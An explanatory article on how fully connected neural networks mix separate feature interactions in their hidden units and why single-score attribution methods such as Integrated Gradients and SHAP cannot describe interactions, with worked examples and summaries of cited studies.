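# Feature entanglement in fully connected networks: how hidden units mix separate interactions, and what that does to attribution

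## What is a feature interaction, and what would it mean to keep interactions separate?

Feature entanglement is the mixing of separate effects inside the hidden (internal) units of a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Its inputs are called features, such as a patient's age or the brightness of one pixel. Some features affect the output on their own and others only in combination. A network that predicts well has to reproduce both kinds of effect, but it doesn't have to compute them in separate units. In the most basic design, the fully connected network, each hidden unit depends on all the features, so the network can add up two unrelated effects correctly even though no unit corresponds to either one.

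The mixing matters to anyone who wants to know why a model produced a given output. A common tool for this is attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to one output, relative to a reference input called the baseline. A doctor may want these scores to check a prediction, and a developer may want them to find a model's faults. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) points out that the best-known methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, score features one at a time and leave out the joint importance of groups. That limit is a different problem from the mixing inside the network, and distinguishing the two requires some definitions.

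### The network, layer by layer

A fully connected network passes its input through a series of layers. Write x for the list of input features and set h₀ = x. Hidden layer k then computes

hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights, bₖ is a list of constants (the biases), and ReLU, the rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units plus a constant, with no ReLU. Apart from small simplifications this is the notation of Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*.

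Each row of Wₖ belongs to one hidden unit and holds one weight for every unit in the layer below. With four features and 100 units in the first layer, W₁ has 400 entries. The design doesn't reserve any unit for a particular effect, and ordinary training leaves hardly any entries at exactly zero. Every first-layer unit therefore depends on all four features, every second-layer unit depends on all 100 first-layer units, and so on.

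A hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, in which each feature's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. The unit then applies a ReLU, which can make the effect of one feature depend on the values of the others. For example, in the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 1.

### Main effects and interactions

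A main effect is the part of a function that depends on one feature alone. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as when "not" reverses the effect of "good" in a film review. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) found an interaction between time and place in records of bird abundance. An eye disease was spreading slowly out of the northeastern United States, so the yearly change differed by region. They also stress that interaction is unrelated to correlation. Two features that are correlated in the data may still affect the output additively, and two independent features may interact.

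For a function f of two features that each take the values 0 and 1, there is a simple test:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The difference f(1,1) − f(0,1) is the effect of raising x₁ when x₂ is 1, and f(1,0) − f(0,0) is the effect of raising x₁ when x₂ is 0. The test subtracts the second difference from the first. If x₁ has the same effect in both cases, the result is zero.

| Function | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Result |
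|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The sum has no interaction. The product has one because it is nonzero only when both features are. The maximum has a negative interaction because once one feature is 1, setting the other to 1 adds nothing. The maximum involves no multiplication, so interaction covers more than the product terms that statisticians put into regressions.

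When features take more than two values, a zero at one set of four points does not rule out an interaction. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the test above, but 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 when the lower value is −1 instead of 0. Two features are free of interaction only if the result is zero for every choice of two values for each, with the remaining features held at any fixed setting. If the function has only two features and they do not interact, then f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, 0) + f(0, x₂) − f(0, 0), where no term depends on both features.

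For smooth functions, Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, use derivatives instead, so that x₁ and x₂ interact if the average square of ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is greater than zero. Tsang, Enouen and Liu note that this definition fails for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. All of its interactions come from the boundaries where the linear pieces meet, and finite differences can still detect them.

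The general definition, which Tsang, Cheng and Liu state for a set I of two or more features, goes as follows. The function f contains the interaction I if and only if there are no functions fᵢ, one for each feature i in I and each independent of its own xᵢ, such that

f(x) = Σ fᵢ(all features except xᵢ), summed over the i in I.

In the example x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), the interactions are the pair {1, 2}, the triple {2, 3, 4}, and the pairs within that triple.

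Whether features interact depends on the function itself, not on how its formula is written. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) gives the example log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃. The formula multiplies x₁² and x₃ inside the logarithm, but for positive values that logarithm equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃), a sum of main effects, so only x₂ and x₃ interact.

Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the output, so a claim that they do is incomplete without the scale. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove this for the Cox model, a standard tool for predicting the time until an event such as death. In the model's usual form, the logarithm of the hazard (the momentary risk of the event) is a weighted sum of the features, with no interactions. But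 the hazard itself and the probability of surviving to a given date both contain interactions. Similarly, on the two-feature test, x₁ + x₂ scores 0, while its exponential scores e² − 2e + 1, or about 2.95. A classifier that is additive in its log-odds will likewise show interactions in its probabilities.

### Interaction order

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it. A three-way interaction can exist only if all three of its pairs also interact. If x₁ and x₂ did not interact, f would be the sum of a function without x₁ and a function without x₂. That sum already meets the condition for having no interaction among x₁, x₂ and x₃, because the third function, the one without x₃, can be zero. The same argument works at every order. Sorokina and colleagues, who credit the observation to the statistician Giles Hooker, use it to save work by testing a triple only after finding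 that all three of its pairs interact.

A function can have every pairwise interaction without having a three-way one. An example is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, where each term omits one feature. We can test for a three-way interaction by running the two-feature test on x₁ and x₂ with x₃ set to 1, running it again with x₃ set to 0, and subtracting the second result from the first. For this function, both runs give 1, so the difference is 0. For x₁x₂x₃, they give 1 and 0, so the difference is 1.

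Among p features there are 2ᵖ − p − 1 possible interactions, so the number grows quickly, from 11 for four features to 1,013 for ten.

### Models that are sums by design

A generalized additive model (GAM) allows main effects only:

g(E[y]) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and g is a link function, which sets the scale on which the effects add up. A reader can plot each fᵢ as a curve and see everything the model does with that feature. Lou and colleagues added selected pairs, Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), and named the result GA²M. They stopped at pairs because a function of two features can still be plotted as a heat map. On many of their datasets, GA²M was nearly as accurate as models without this restriction. They attributed this to the difficulty of estimating high-dimensional functions from limited data.

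How much the restriction affects accuracy varies by dataset. On California house prices, *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (Tsang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports errors of 0.506 for a GAM, 0.435 for GA²M and 0.445 for a fully connected network, in units of the outcome's standard deviation, so pairs were enough. On hourly bicycle rentals the errors were 0.55, 0.307 and 0.22, so pairs closed most of the gap but not all of it. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) analyzed trained models and found that main effects and pairs often account for most of the variance in the output.

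The functional ANOVA, named after the analysis of variance, extends the same kind of sum to all orders. It writes a function as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

up to a term in all the features, and for independent features *SAILS* (2026), a paper on measuring interactions, gives the usual centring rule: each term must average to zero over any one of its own features. Without some such rule the same function splits up in many ways, as Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, show with a two-feature example. A GAM keeps the constant and the first sum, and GA²M keeps the second sum as well.

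### One function, two networks

A small example from Tsang, Liu and colleagues will serve throughout:

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Each feature varies independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Because x₂ averages to zero, x₁ has no effect on average, and the same is true of the other three features. The constant and the main effects in the functional ANOVA are therefore all zero, and only the terms x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ remain. The function contains two of the 11 possible interactions among four features.

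A separated network for this function consists of two smaller networks. One computes r₁(x₁, x₂) from x₁ and x₂, and the other computes r₂(x₃, x₄) from x₃ and x₄. Every weight that would connect them is zero. The output is r₁ + r₂, with no ReLU applied. Two heat maps, one of r₁ and one of r₂, could therefore show the whole model.

Such a network is easy to construct by hand. The product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so computing it only requires squaring x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A weighted sum of units of the form ReLU(s − c), with different constants c, can approximate s² as closely as desired. One hidden layer is enough, with some units handling the first pair and the rest handling the second.

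An entangled unit is a hidden unit that combines the features of two or more separate true interactions. Tsang, Liu and colleagues formally require that paths of nonzero weights connect the unit to all of those features and to the output. Here, an entangled unit has paths from x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. A unit connected only to x₁ and x₃ also mixes features, but it is not entangled because it lacks some of the features of each true interaction.

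A network can have entangled units and still compute the same function as the separated network. If the separated network's output is z, we can add a hidden layer of two units, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and make the new output the first unit minus the second. This difference equals z for every input, so no prediction changes, but both new units depend on all four features and are entangled. Each unit also contains an interaction between x₁ and x₃ that the function lacks. With x₂ and x₄ fixed at 1, z is x₁ + x₃ (treating the two products as exact), and the two-feature test on x₁ and x₃, with values −1 and 1, gives 2 for each unit, and these results cancel in the output.

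Friedman and Popescu noted the same kind of cancellation in models that add up many if-then rules. They advise analysing the full predictive equation rather than its individual components, because rules that involve several variables can offset one another.

The link is firmer in the other direction. Tsang, Cheng and Liu prove that features that interact in the output must be connected to a common hidden unit through paths of nonzero weights. Two features that share no such unit therefore cannot interact. But in an ordinary fully connected network, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so all the features feed into common units in the first layer and the theorem doesn't rule out any interactions.

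Interaction is thus a property of the function, while entanglement is a property of the network that computes it. Redesigning the network can remove the entanglement of the two pairs without changing any prediction, but removing the interaction between x₁ and x₂ would change the predictions. When x₁ and x₂ both go from a baseline of 0 to 1, their product rises by 1, although neither change alone would have moved it. Dividing that 1 between two attribution scores is a problem in both the separated and the entangled network. An attribution method that only compares outputs for different inputs must give both networks the same scores, but a method that passes credit backwards from unit to unit may give them different ones.

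## How does a fully connected network come to mix interactions that are separate in the data?

A fully connected network mixes interactions partly because of how its units are connected. Tsang, Cheng and Liu proved that interacting features must share a hidden unit. Suppose the network's output contains an interaction I, but no hidden unit has paths of nonzero weights from all of I's features. Every unit in the last hidden layer then lacks at least one feature of I. We can group those units by the first feature of I that each one lacks. The output is a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, so it is also a sum of group totals, each of which does not depend on one feature of I. By definition, a function that can be written as such a sum does not contain I, which contradicts the assumption that the output does.

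Conversely, features that share a unit usually interact in the output. Exceptions require exact cancellation, as in ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. One unit's weights must then be the exact negatives of the other's, and Tsang, Cheng and Liu note that random fluctuations in training make that very unlikely. A fully connected network trained on y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ will therefore almost certainly contain all 11 possible interactions, not just the two true ones. Training can make the other nine small but will hardly ever make them zero.

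Within a single unit, the size of an interaction depends mainly on the smaller of the weights involved. For the unit ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂), with both features between −1 and 1, Tsang, Cheng and Liu find the best quadratic approximation and take the coefficient of x₁x₂ as the strength of the interaction. Its absolute value is

¾ · (1 − m²/(5M²)) · m

where m is the smaller and M the larger of |α₁| and |α₂|. Two weights of 1 give a strength of 0.6, while weights of 1 and 0.1 give about 0.075. A unit can thus depend on all four features in the strict sense and still be, for practical purposes, a unit for x₁ and x₂ alone.

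Before training, the weights are random and of similar size, so nearly every unit mixes all four features substantially. Whether the mixing lasts depends on whether removing it lowers the quantity that training minimizes.

### Two exact networks for one function

The arithmetic is easiest with units that square a weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU. A product can be written as a difference of two squares, and trained networks do find this solution. *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* (2018) describes networks made of small subnetworks that each receive one weighted sum of the features. In one such network, two subnetworks combined to represent the product x₃x₄ this way.

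Four squaring units are enough for the separated version of the running example:

y = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ + x₄)² − (x₃ − x₄)²]

Two of the units use only x₁ and x₂, and the other two use only x₃ and x₄. But four units that each use all the features can compute the same function:

y = ⅛(a + b − c − d)

- a = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)²
- b = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)²
- c = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)²
- d = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)²

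Expanding the squares gives these coefficients:

| | Each xᵢ² | x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ | x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ | x₁x₄ and x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| c | 1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| d | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| a + b − c − d | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Every unit contains all six pairwise interactions at equal strength. The four unwanted ones cancel in the sum, and dividing by 8 leaves x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

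Deleting the unit (x₃ − x₄)² from the separated version disrupts only the second product. Deleting d from the mixed version lowers the coefficients of both products from 1 to 0.75. It also introduces four interactions that the function doesn't have, each with a coefficient of 0.25 or −0.25.

There are also infinitely many versions in between. Write s for x₁ + x₂ and t for x₃ + x₄. For any angle θ,

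(s cos θ + t sin θ)² + (s sin θ − t cos θ)² = s² + t²

so a network can replace the squares of s and t with the two squares on the left, and do the same with x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄. An angle of 0° gives the separated version and 45° gives the mixed one. Only multiples of 90° keep the pairs apart.

All of these networks give the same output on every input, so they have the same loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. More data would not change that. Only a few angles separate the pairs, and random starting weights have no particular tendency to lead to them, so if the loss were the only influence, we should expect these units to end up mixed.

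### What a penalty on the weights changes

The training loss often includes a penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values.

A squaring unit contributes v(w · x)² to the output, where w is its list of feature weights and v is its output weight. Doubling w and dividing v by four changes the penalty but not the contribution, so the two versions should be compared at the scales that minimize their penalties. A unit's minimum L2 penalty depends only on |v| · ‖w‖₂², where ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared feature weights. Its minimum L1 penalty depends only on |v| · ‖w‖₁², where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature weights.

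| Version | Size of v | Feature weights in each unit | \|v\| · ‖w‖₂² | \|v\| · ‖w‖₁² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | 1/4 | two of size 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1/8 | four of size 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

The L2 penalty is therefore the same for both versions. At the scale that minimizes it, the squared weights of all four units sum to about 4.76. The L1 totals are about 7.56 for the separated version and 9.52 for the mixed one. Across all angles θ, the L1 penalty is lowest where the pairs are separate and highest at 45°.

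The tie between separated and mixed units under L2 depends on the two products having equal strength. For 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, separated units have an L2 penalty about 1.3% lower than units that mix the pairs evenly. This favors separation only weakly, so training may not move the units far toward it.

ReLU networks approximate these squares with many short linear pieces, so the unwanted interactions cancel only approximately. *Modeling Nonlinear Feature Interactions with Product-Unit Residual Networks* (2026) uses Friedman-1, a synthetic benchmark with one dominant pairwise interaction, to compare ordinary networks with networks that contain multiplying units. The ordinary networks spread interaction strength over more pairs of features, but the comparison relies on SHAP-based rankings, so some of the spread may come from the scoring method.

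The change to ReLU units also breaks the tie under an L2 penalty. With features between −1 and 1, the squares (x₁ + x₂)²/4 and (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)²/8 both have a slope of 1 in the sum being squared at the ends of their ranges. In both cases, the ReLU units on each side of zero must therefore supply a total slope of 1. The L2 penalty on a ReLU unit depends on |v| times the length of its weight vector, which is √2 for x₁ + x₂ and 2 for the sum of all four features. If the biases carry no penalty and the fit has to hold over the whole range, the mixed version therefore has a penalty about 41% larger. With ReLU units, then, either penalty somewhat favors separating the pairs in the first layer.

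### Measuring the mixing in trained networks

Tsang, Liu and colleagues counted the entangled units in trained networks. A unit captures a pair of interacting features if paths of nonzero weights connect it to both features and to the output, and it is entangled if it captures both pairs.

They trained ReLU networks with four inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and one output to fit y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. They used 30,000 samples, split equally between training, validation and testing. They ran ten trials and compared L1 regularization, L2 regularization and no regularization, tuning the regularization strength on the validation data. Since hardly any trained weight is exactly zero, they set every weight below a threshold to zero before tracing the paths, and repeated the count for thresholds from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹. They ignored units that captured neither pair.

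With L1 or L2 regularization, the first layer kept the two pairs mostly separate. In the second layer, at every threshold, nearly all the units that captured either pair captured both. Tsang, Liu and colleagues conclude that regularization does very little to prevent entanglement, and they propose a network design that prevents it.

These networks had 100 units per layer for two products, so a shortage of units can't explain this result. In language models, researchers often attribute shared units to superposition, in which a layer stores more learned properties than it has dimensions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, describes a phenomenon similar to this result, called "incidental polysemanticity", in which units overlap even though the network has enough of them.

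The first-layer result has some independent support. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020) examined first-layer weights in networks trained on a more complicated synthetic function, in which two features act only on their own. The weights fitted the paper's hypothesis that a large, properly regularized network confines such main effects to a small share of first-layer units. The paper concludes that networks "naturally separate different interactions in the first hidden layer".

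The second layer probably differs so much from the first because the first has already computed the pieces of both products, and the remaining layers only have to carry the sum of the two products to the output. A ReLU layer can carry a number z with two units, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Their values are never negative, so each later layer can pass them on unchanged, using one weight of size 1 for each. Carrying the sum this way takes two weights per layer, while carrying the products separately takes four. The weights leading into the second layer have the same total size in both cases. Merging the products early therefore reduces the total penalty on the weights, so the same regularization that helps to separate the first layer may encourage mixing in the second.

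### What the count includes and what it leaves out

The definition counts paths without regard to their strength, so a unit that takes 99% of its signal from one pair counts the same as a unit that draws on both equally. In a wide layer, this makes a high score almost inevitable. Suppose that half of the 100 first-layer units serve each pair, and that each weight into the second layer has an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. About 99% of the second-layer units that receive any input will then receive it from both halves. If the chance is only 5%, the figure is still 86%. A layer with sparse random wiring would therefore look almost completely entangled.

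The definition also doesn't require the unit to contain an interaction between the pairs. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two products, each between −1 and 1, and consider the unit ReLU(r₁ + r₂ + 2). Its input is never negative, so its value is always r₁ + r₂ + 2. This sum contains no interaction between the pairs, but the definition classes the unit as entangled because it has paths from all four features. The unit does mix the effects, since its value doesn't reveal how much came from each product. But the mixing is additive, and a reader who knew the weights below the unit could undo it.

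The threshold also makes the count depend on how the weights are scaled. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes exactly the same function, but some weights may cross the threshold and change the count. A penalty on the weights limits this rescaling, so comparing two regularized networks is safer than comparing a regularized network with an unregularized one. High thresholds also delete weights that the network's predictions depend on, so the remaining paths may belong to a network that no longer predicts well.

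Leaving out the units that capture neither pair affects the count in the opposite direction. A first-layer unit that depends only on x₁ and x₃ responds to a combination of one feature from each product. That combination has no role in the function, yet the unit is excluded from the percentage.

Finally, the definition doesn't account for cancellation, so we can't use it to tell whether entanglement affects the output. In this experiment the effect was very small. Tsang, Liu and colleagues report that their redesigned network had a root-mean-square error of 0.0013, similar to that of the ordinary network, on an outcome with a standard deviation of about 0.47. For independent features, the terms of the functional ANOVA are uncorrelated, so a stray term c·x₁x₃ in the output would add c²/9 to the mean squared error. A root-mean-square error of 0.0013 therefore limits c to about 0.004, while each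 true product has a coefficient of 1. The ordinary networks had learned a function that keeps the pairs almost perfectly separate, even though nearly all their second-layer units drew on both pairs.

### A simple feature mixed in with a complex one

Layers can also mix an interaction with a feature that can be used on its own. Lu and Yang (2019), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, built a small classification problem with three features. The label is 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and x₃ is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The condition on x₁ and x₂ is a version of XOR (exclusive or), which requires a hidden layer because no single straight line can separate the two classes. The condition on x₃ is a cutoff that the final layer could apply directly to x₃.

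Lu and Yang trained a fully connected network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and plotted its weights as a heat map. The first layer preserved the value of x₃, but the second layer mixed it with everything else. They propose an architecture with gates that send simple features straight to the final layer.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the label depends on both conditions at once. All three features interact in their effect on the probability of a label of 1, because x₃ has no effect when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. On the log-odds scale, however, a network can classify every case correctly by adding a term that rises with x₃ to a large negative term that applies only when the signs differ. The second layer therefore didn't have to mix x₃ with the other features, although doing so is also compatible with the label. The evidence is a single heat map. Since x₃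 acts alone in the separated solution, the mixed units combine an interaction with a main effect, so they are not entangled in the sense defined above.

### Later evidence, for and against

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. The most similar experiment is in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, by Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026). They divided 48 features into three blocks of 16 and used a target with two interactions, one between the first and middle blocks and one between the middle and last blocks. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on 8,000 examples, with an L1 penalty, and sorted the units by the size of their weights on each block.

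Most of the ReLU units had substantial weights on all three blocks. In a bilinear layer of the same width, whose units each multiply two linear functions of the input, the active units specialized in one interaction or the other. Nema and colleagues also removed units one at a time, starting with those that mattered most for the first interaction. In the ReLU network, this degraded the second interaction in proportion to the first, but in the bilinear network they could remove nearly all of the first interaction while keeping more than 90% of the second. This test addresses one objection to counting paths, because it measures how the shared units affect the output.

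This result also differs from the earlier one in that the mixing occurred in the first hidden layer, despite an L1 penalty. The two interactions here share a block of features, unlike those in the earlier experiment. Tsang, Cheng and Liu had met a similar difficulty with x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions. When they tried to read interactions of any order from the first-layer weights, their method often reported a single three-way interaction instead of the three pairs. They left open whether the method failed to separate the pairs or the network had merged them. The separation in the first layer of the earlier experiment may therefore depend on the interactions having no features in common.

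The distribution of the inputs may also matter. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, study the early training of networks with one hidden layer that start from very small weights. At first the output is close to zero, so the units barely affect one another. Each unit turns towards a direction in which its own activation correlates more strongly with the target, or with the target's negative if its output weight is negative. They prove that if the data fall into clusters, with a different feature predicting the target in each, every stable direction belongs to a single cluster. Directions that mix clusters are unstable, so almost every unit moves away from them and specializes.

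For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the same quantity is the average product of the target and the activation of a ReLU unit whose weight vector has length 1. With features uniform between −1 and 1, the average is about 0.047 if the unit gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight and the others none, and about 0.041 if it weights all four equally. Early training from small weights would therefore pull units modestly towards separating the two interactions. With normally distributed features, both averages are about 0.20, so there is no pull either way. Tsang, Liu and colleagues used uniform features and Nema and colleagues used normal ones, which could be another reason their first layers differed, though this is untested.

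Abedsoltan and colleagues trained ordinary one-hidden-layer networks of 4,096 units on data with 25 clusters and 60 features. They called a unit specialized if its weight vector lay almost entirely along the two features relevant to one cluster. About 16% of the active ReLU units met this standard, as did 78% of the active units in networks that used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. When they randomized the directions of the weights, practically none did. Units can therefore specialize without a special architecture or information about the clusters, although most of the active ReLU units did not.

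*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes a more general argument against mixing. It gives the example of a language model that uses the same layers to look up the Eiffel Tower's city and to do arithmetic on the months of the year. If these two computations interacted, they would interfere and could produce wrong answers, so training should discourage the interaction. This argument is sound for interference that reaches the output, but weaker for interference that cancels before the output, as it does among the four mixed squaring units. It is also most persuasive for computations that the model rarely needs at the same time, which resemble the clusters of Abedsoltan and colleagues. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, both products contribute to nearly every output, and units that mix them can still give the right total.

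## Why can one score per input not describe an interaction?

The four mixed squaring units cancel one another's unwanted interactions before the output. The mixing therefore doesn't affect attribution methods that use only the network's outputs or the slopes of those outputs, such as input gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. These methods still handle interactions poorly because they divide a joint effect into separate scores, which don't show which features acted together.

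### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

The input gradient scores each feature by the slope of the output in that feature:

∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the input x

The gradient of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ with respect to x₁ is x₂, so at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) every feature has a gradient of 1. A gradient describes only very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2. The function is flat beyond x = 1, so its gradient at 2 is zero even though the feature produced the whole change.

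Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. A sum over 20 to 300 points usually approximates the integral well enough.

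Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. With a single baseline, v(S) is the output when the features in S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. Start at the baseline, switch the features to their input values one at a time in random order, and note how much the output changes when feature i switches. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. For x₁x₂ with both features going from 0 to 1, whichever feature switches second gets the whole change of 1. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each gets ½.

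SHAP, the most widely used form, normally replaces the single baseline with an average over data. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of v(S). The observational version draws the features outside S from their distribution given the values in S, while the interventional version ignores that dependence. The interventional version is much easier to estimate and is the usual choice. The two are the same when the features are independent.

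Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide a joint effect differently. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full change of 1, because x₁ is the smaller feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

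### Completeness and linearity

Both methods satisfy two conditions that many researchers consider desirable. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

If the baseline is a distribution, the average output over that distribution takes the place of f(x′). Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of functions to be the same weighted sum of their scores:

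φ(af + bg) = aφ(f) + bφ(g)

The gradient is linear but not complete. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the components of the gradient of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ add up to 4, but the output is only 2 higher than at (0, 0, 0, 0).

These conditions work well for a function with no interactions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) combines completeness with the rule that a feature the function ignores must score zero, and shows that if a function depends on one feature alone, that feature must receive f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ) and the others zero. Linearity extends this result to any sum of one-feature functions, so in an additive model all methods that meet the conditions agree, and each score is exactly the feature's own contribution.

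For x₁x₂, completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, but the conditions don't determine how to divide that 1 between the inputs. No division can show that the effect was joint.

### Three functions with the same scores

The three functions below all output 2 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline, where every feature is zero.

| Function | IG and Shapley score of each feature | Gradient of each feature | Fall if x₁ = 0 | Fall if x₁ = x₂ = 0 | Fall if x₁ = x₃ = 0 |
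|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from the baseline to the input. The slope of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ in x₁ is x₂, which equals α on that line, so its average is ½. The same calculation gives ½ for every feature in both product functions, and the third function has a slope of ½ everywhere. The Shapley values follow from splitting each product equally between its features.

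Setting x₁ and x₂ to zero lowers the output by 1 for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and for the linear function, but by 2 for x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which loses both of its products. The scores for x₁ and x₂ add up to ½ + ½ = 1 in all three cases, so you can't predict this difference from them. Setting x₁ and x₃ to zero instead lowers x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ by 2 and x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ by 1. The gradients distinguish the linear function from the other two, but they don't show which features are multiplied together either.

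The same result holds without the zero baseline. If the baseline is instead the distribution from the running example, with independent features uniform between −1 and 1, every product averages to zero unless the method has fixed both of its features, so the Shapley values are again ½ for all three functions.

Subtracting the second function from the first shows how much the scores leave out:

(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄) − (x₁x₃ + x₂x₄) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

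This difference contains four pairwise interactions, but both methods give every feature a score of zero at (1, 1, 1, 1). Because both methods are linear in the model, we could add any multiple of this difference to any four-feature model without changing its scores at this input.

Günther and colleagues point out that the SHAP values for one input with d features supply d equations, while the prediction leaves 2ᵈ − 1 of the averages v(S) unknown. With four features, there are 4 equations for 15 unknowns, which leaves 11 degrees of freedom, the same as the number of possible interactions among four features. With ten features, there are 10 equations for 1,023 unknowns, which leaves 1,013 degrees of freedom.

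A different rule for dividing the output would have the same limitation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive and build attributions up from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In their two-feature example, the score of x₁ is the average output with x₁ held fixed and the other feature spread evenly between 0 and 1. If we extend that rule to four features, both product functions give each feature ½ + ¼ = ¾ at (1, 1, 1, 1). The linear function now gives each feature a different score, 1.25, but the two pairings still have identical scores.

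Scores for several predictions contain more information than scores for one. If x₂ changes from 1 to 0, the score of x₁ falls from ½ to 0 in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but stays at ½ in x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, write that an interaction "cannot be detected from the attributions alone", which is true of the scores for a single prediction. They treat each score as a function of the input and apply the attribution method to that function, which produces scores for pairs of features. Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged that their work did not address interactions.

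### When a score of zero or a high score misleads

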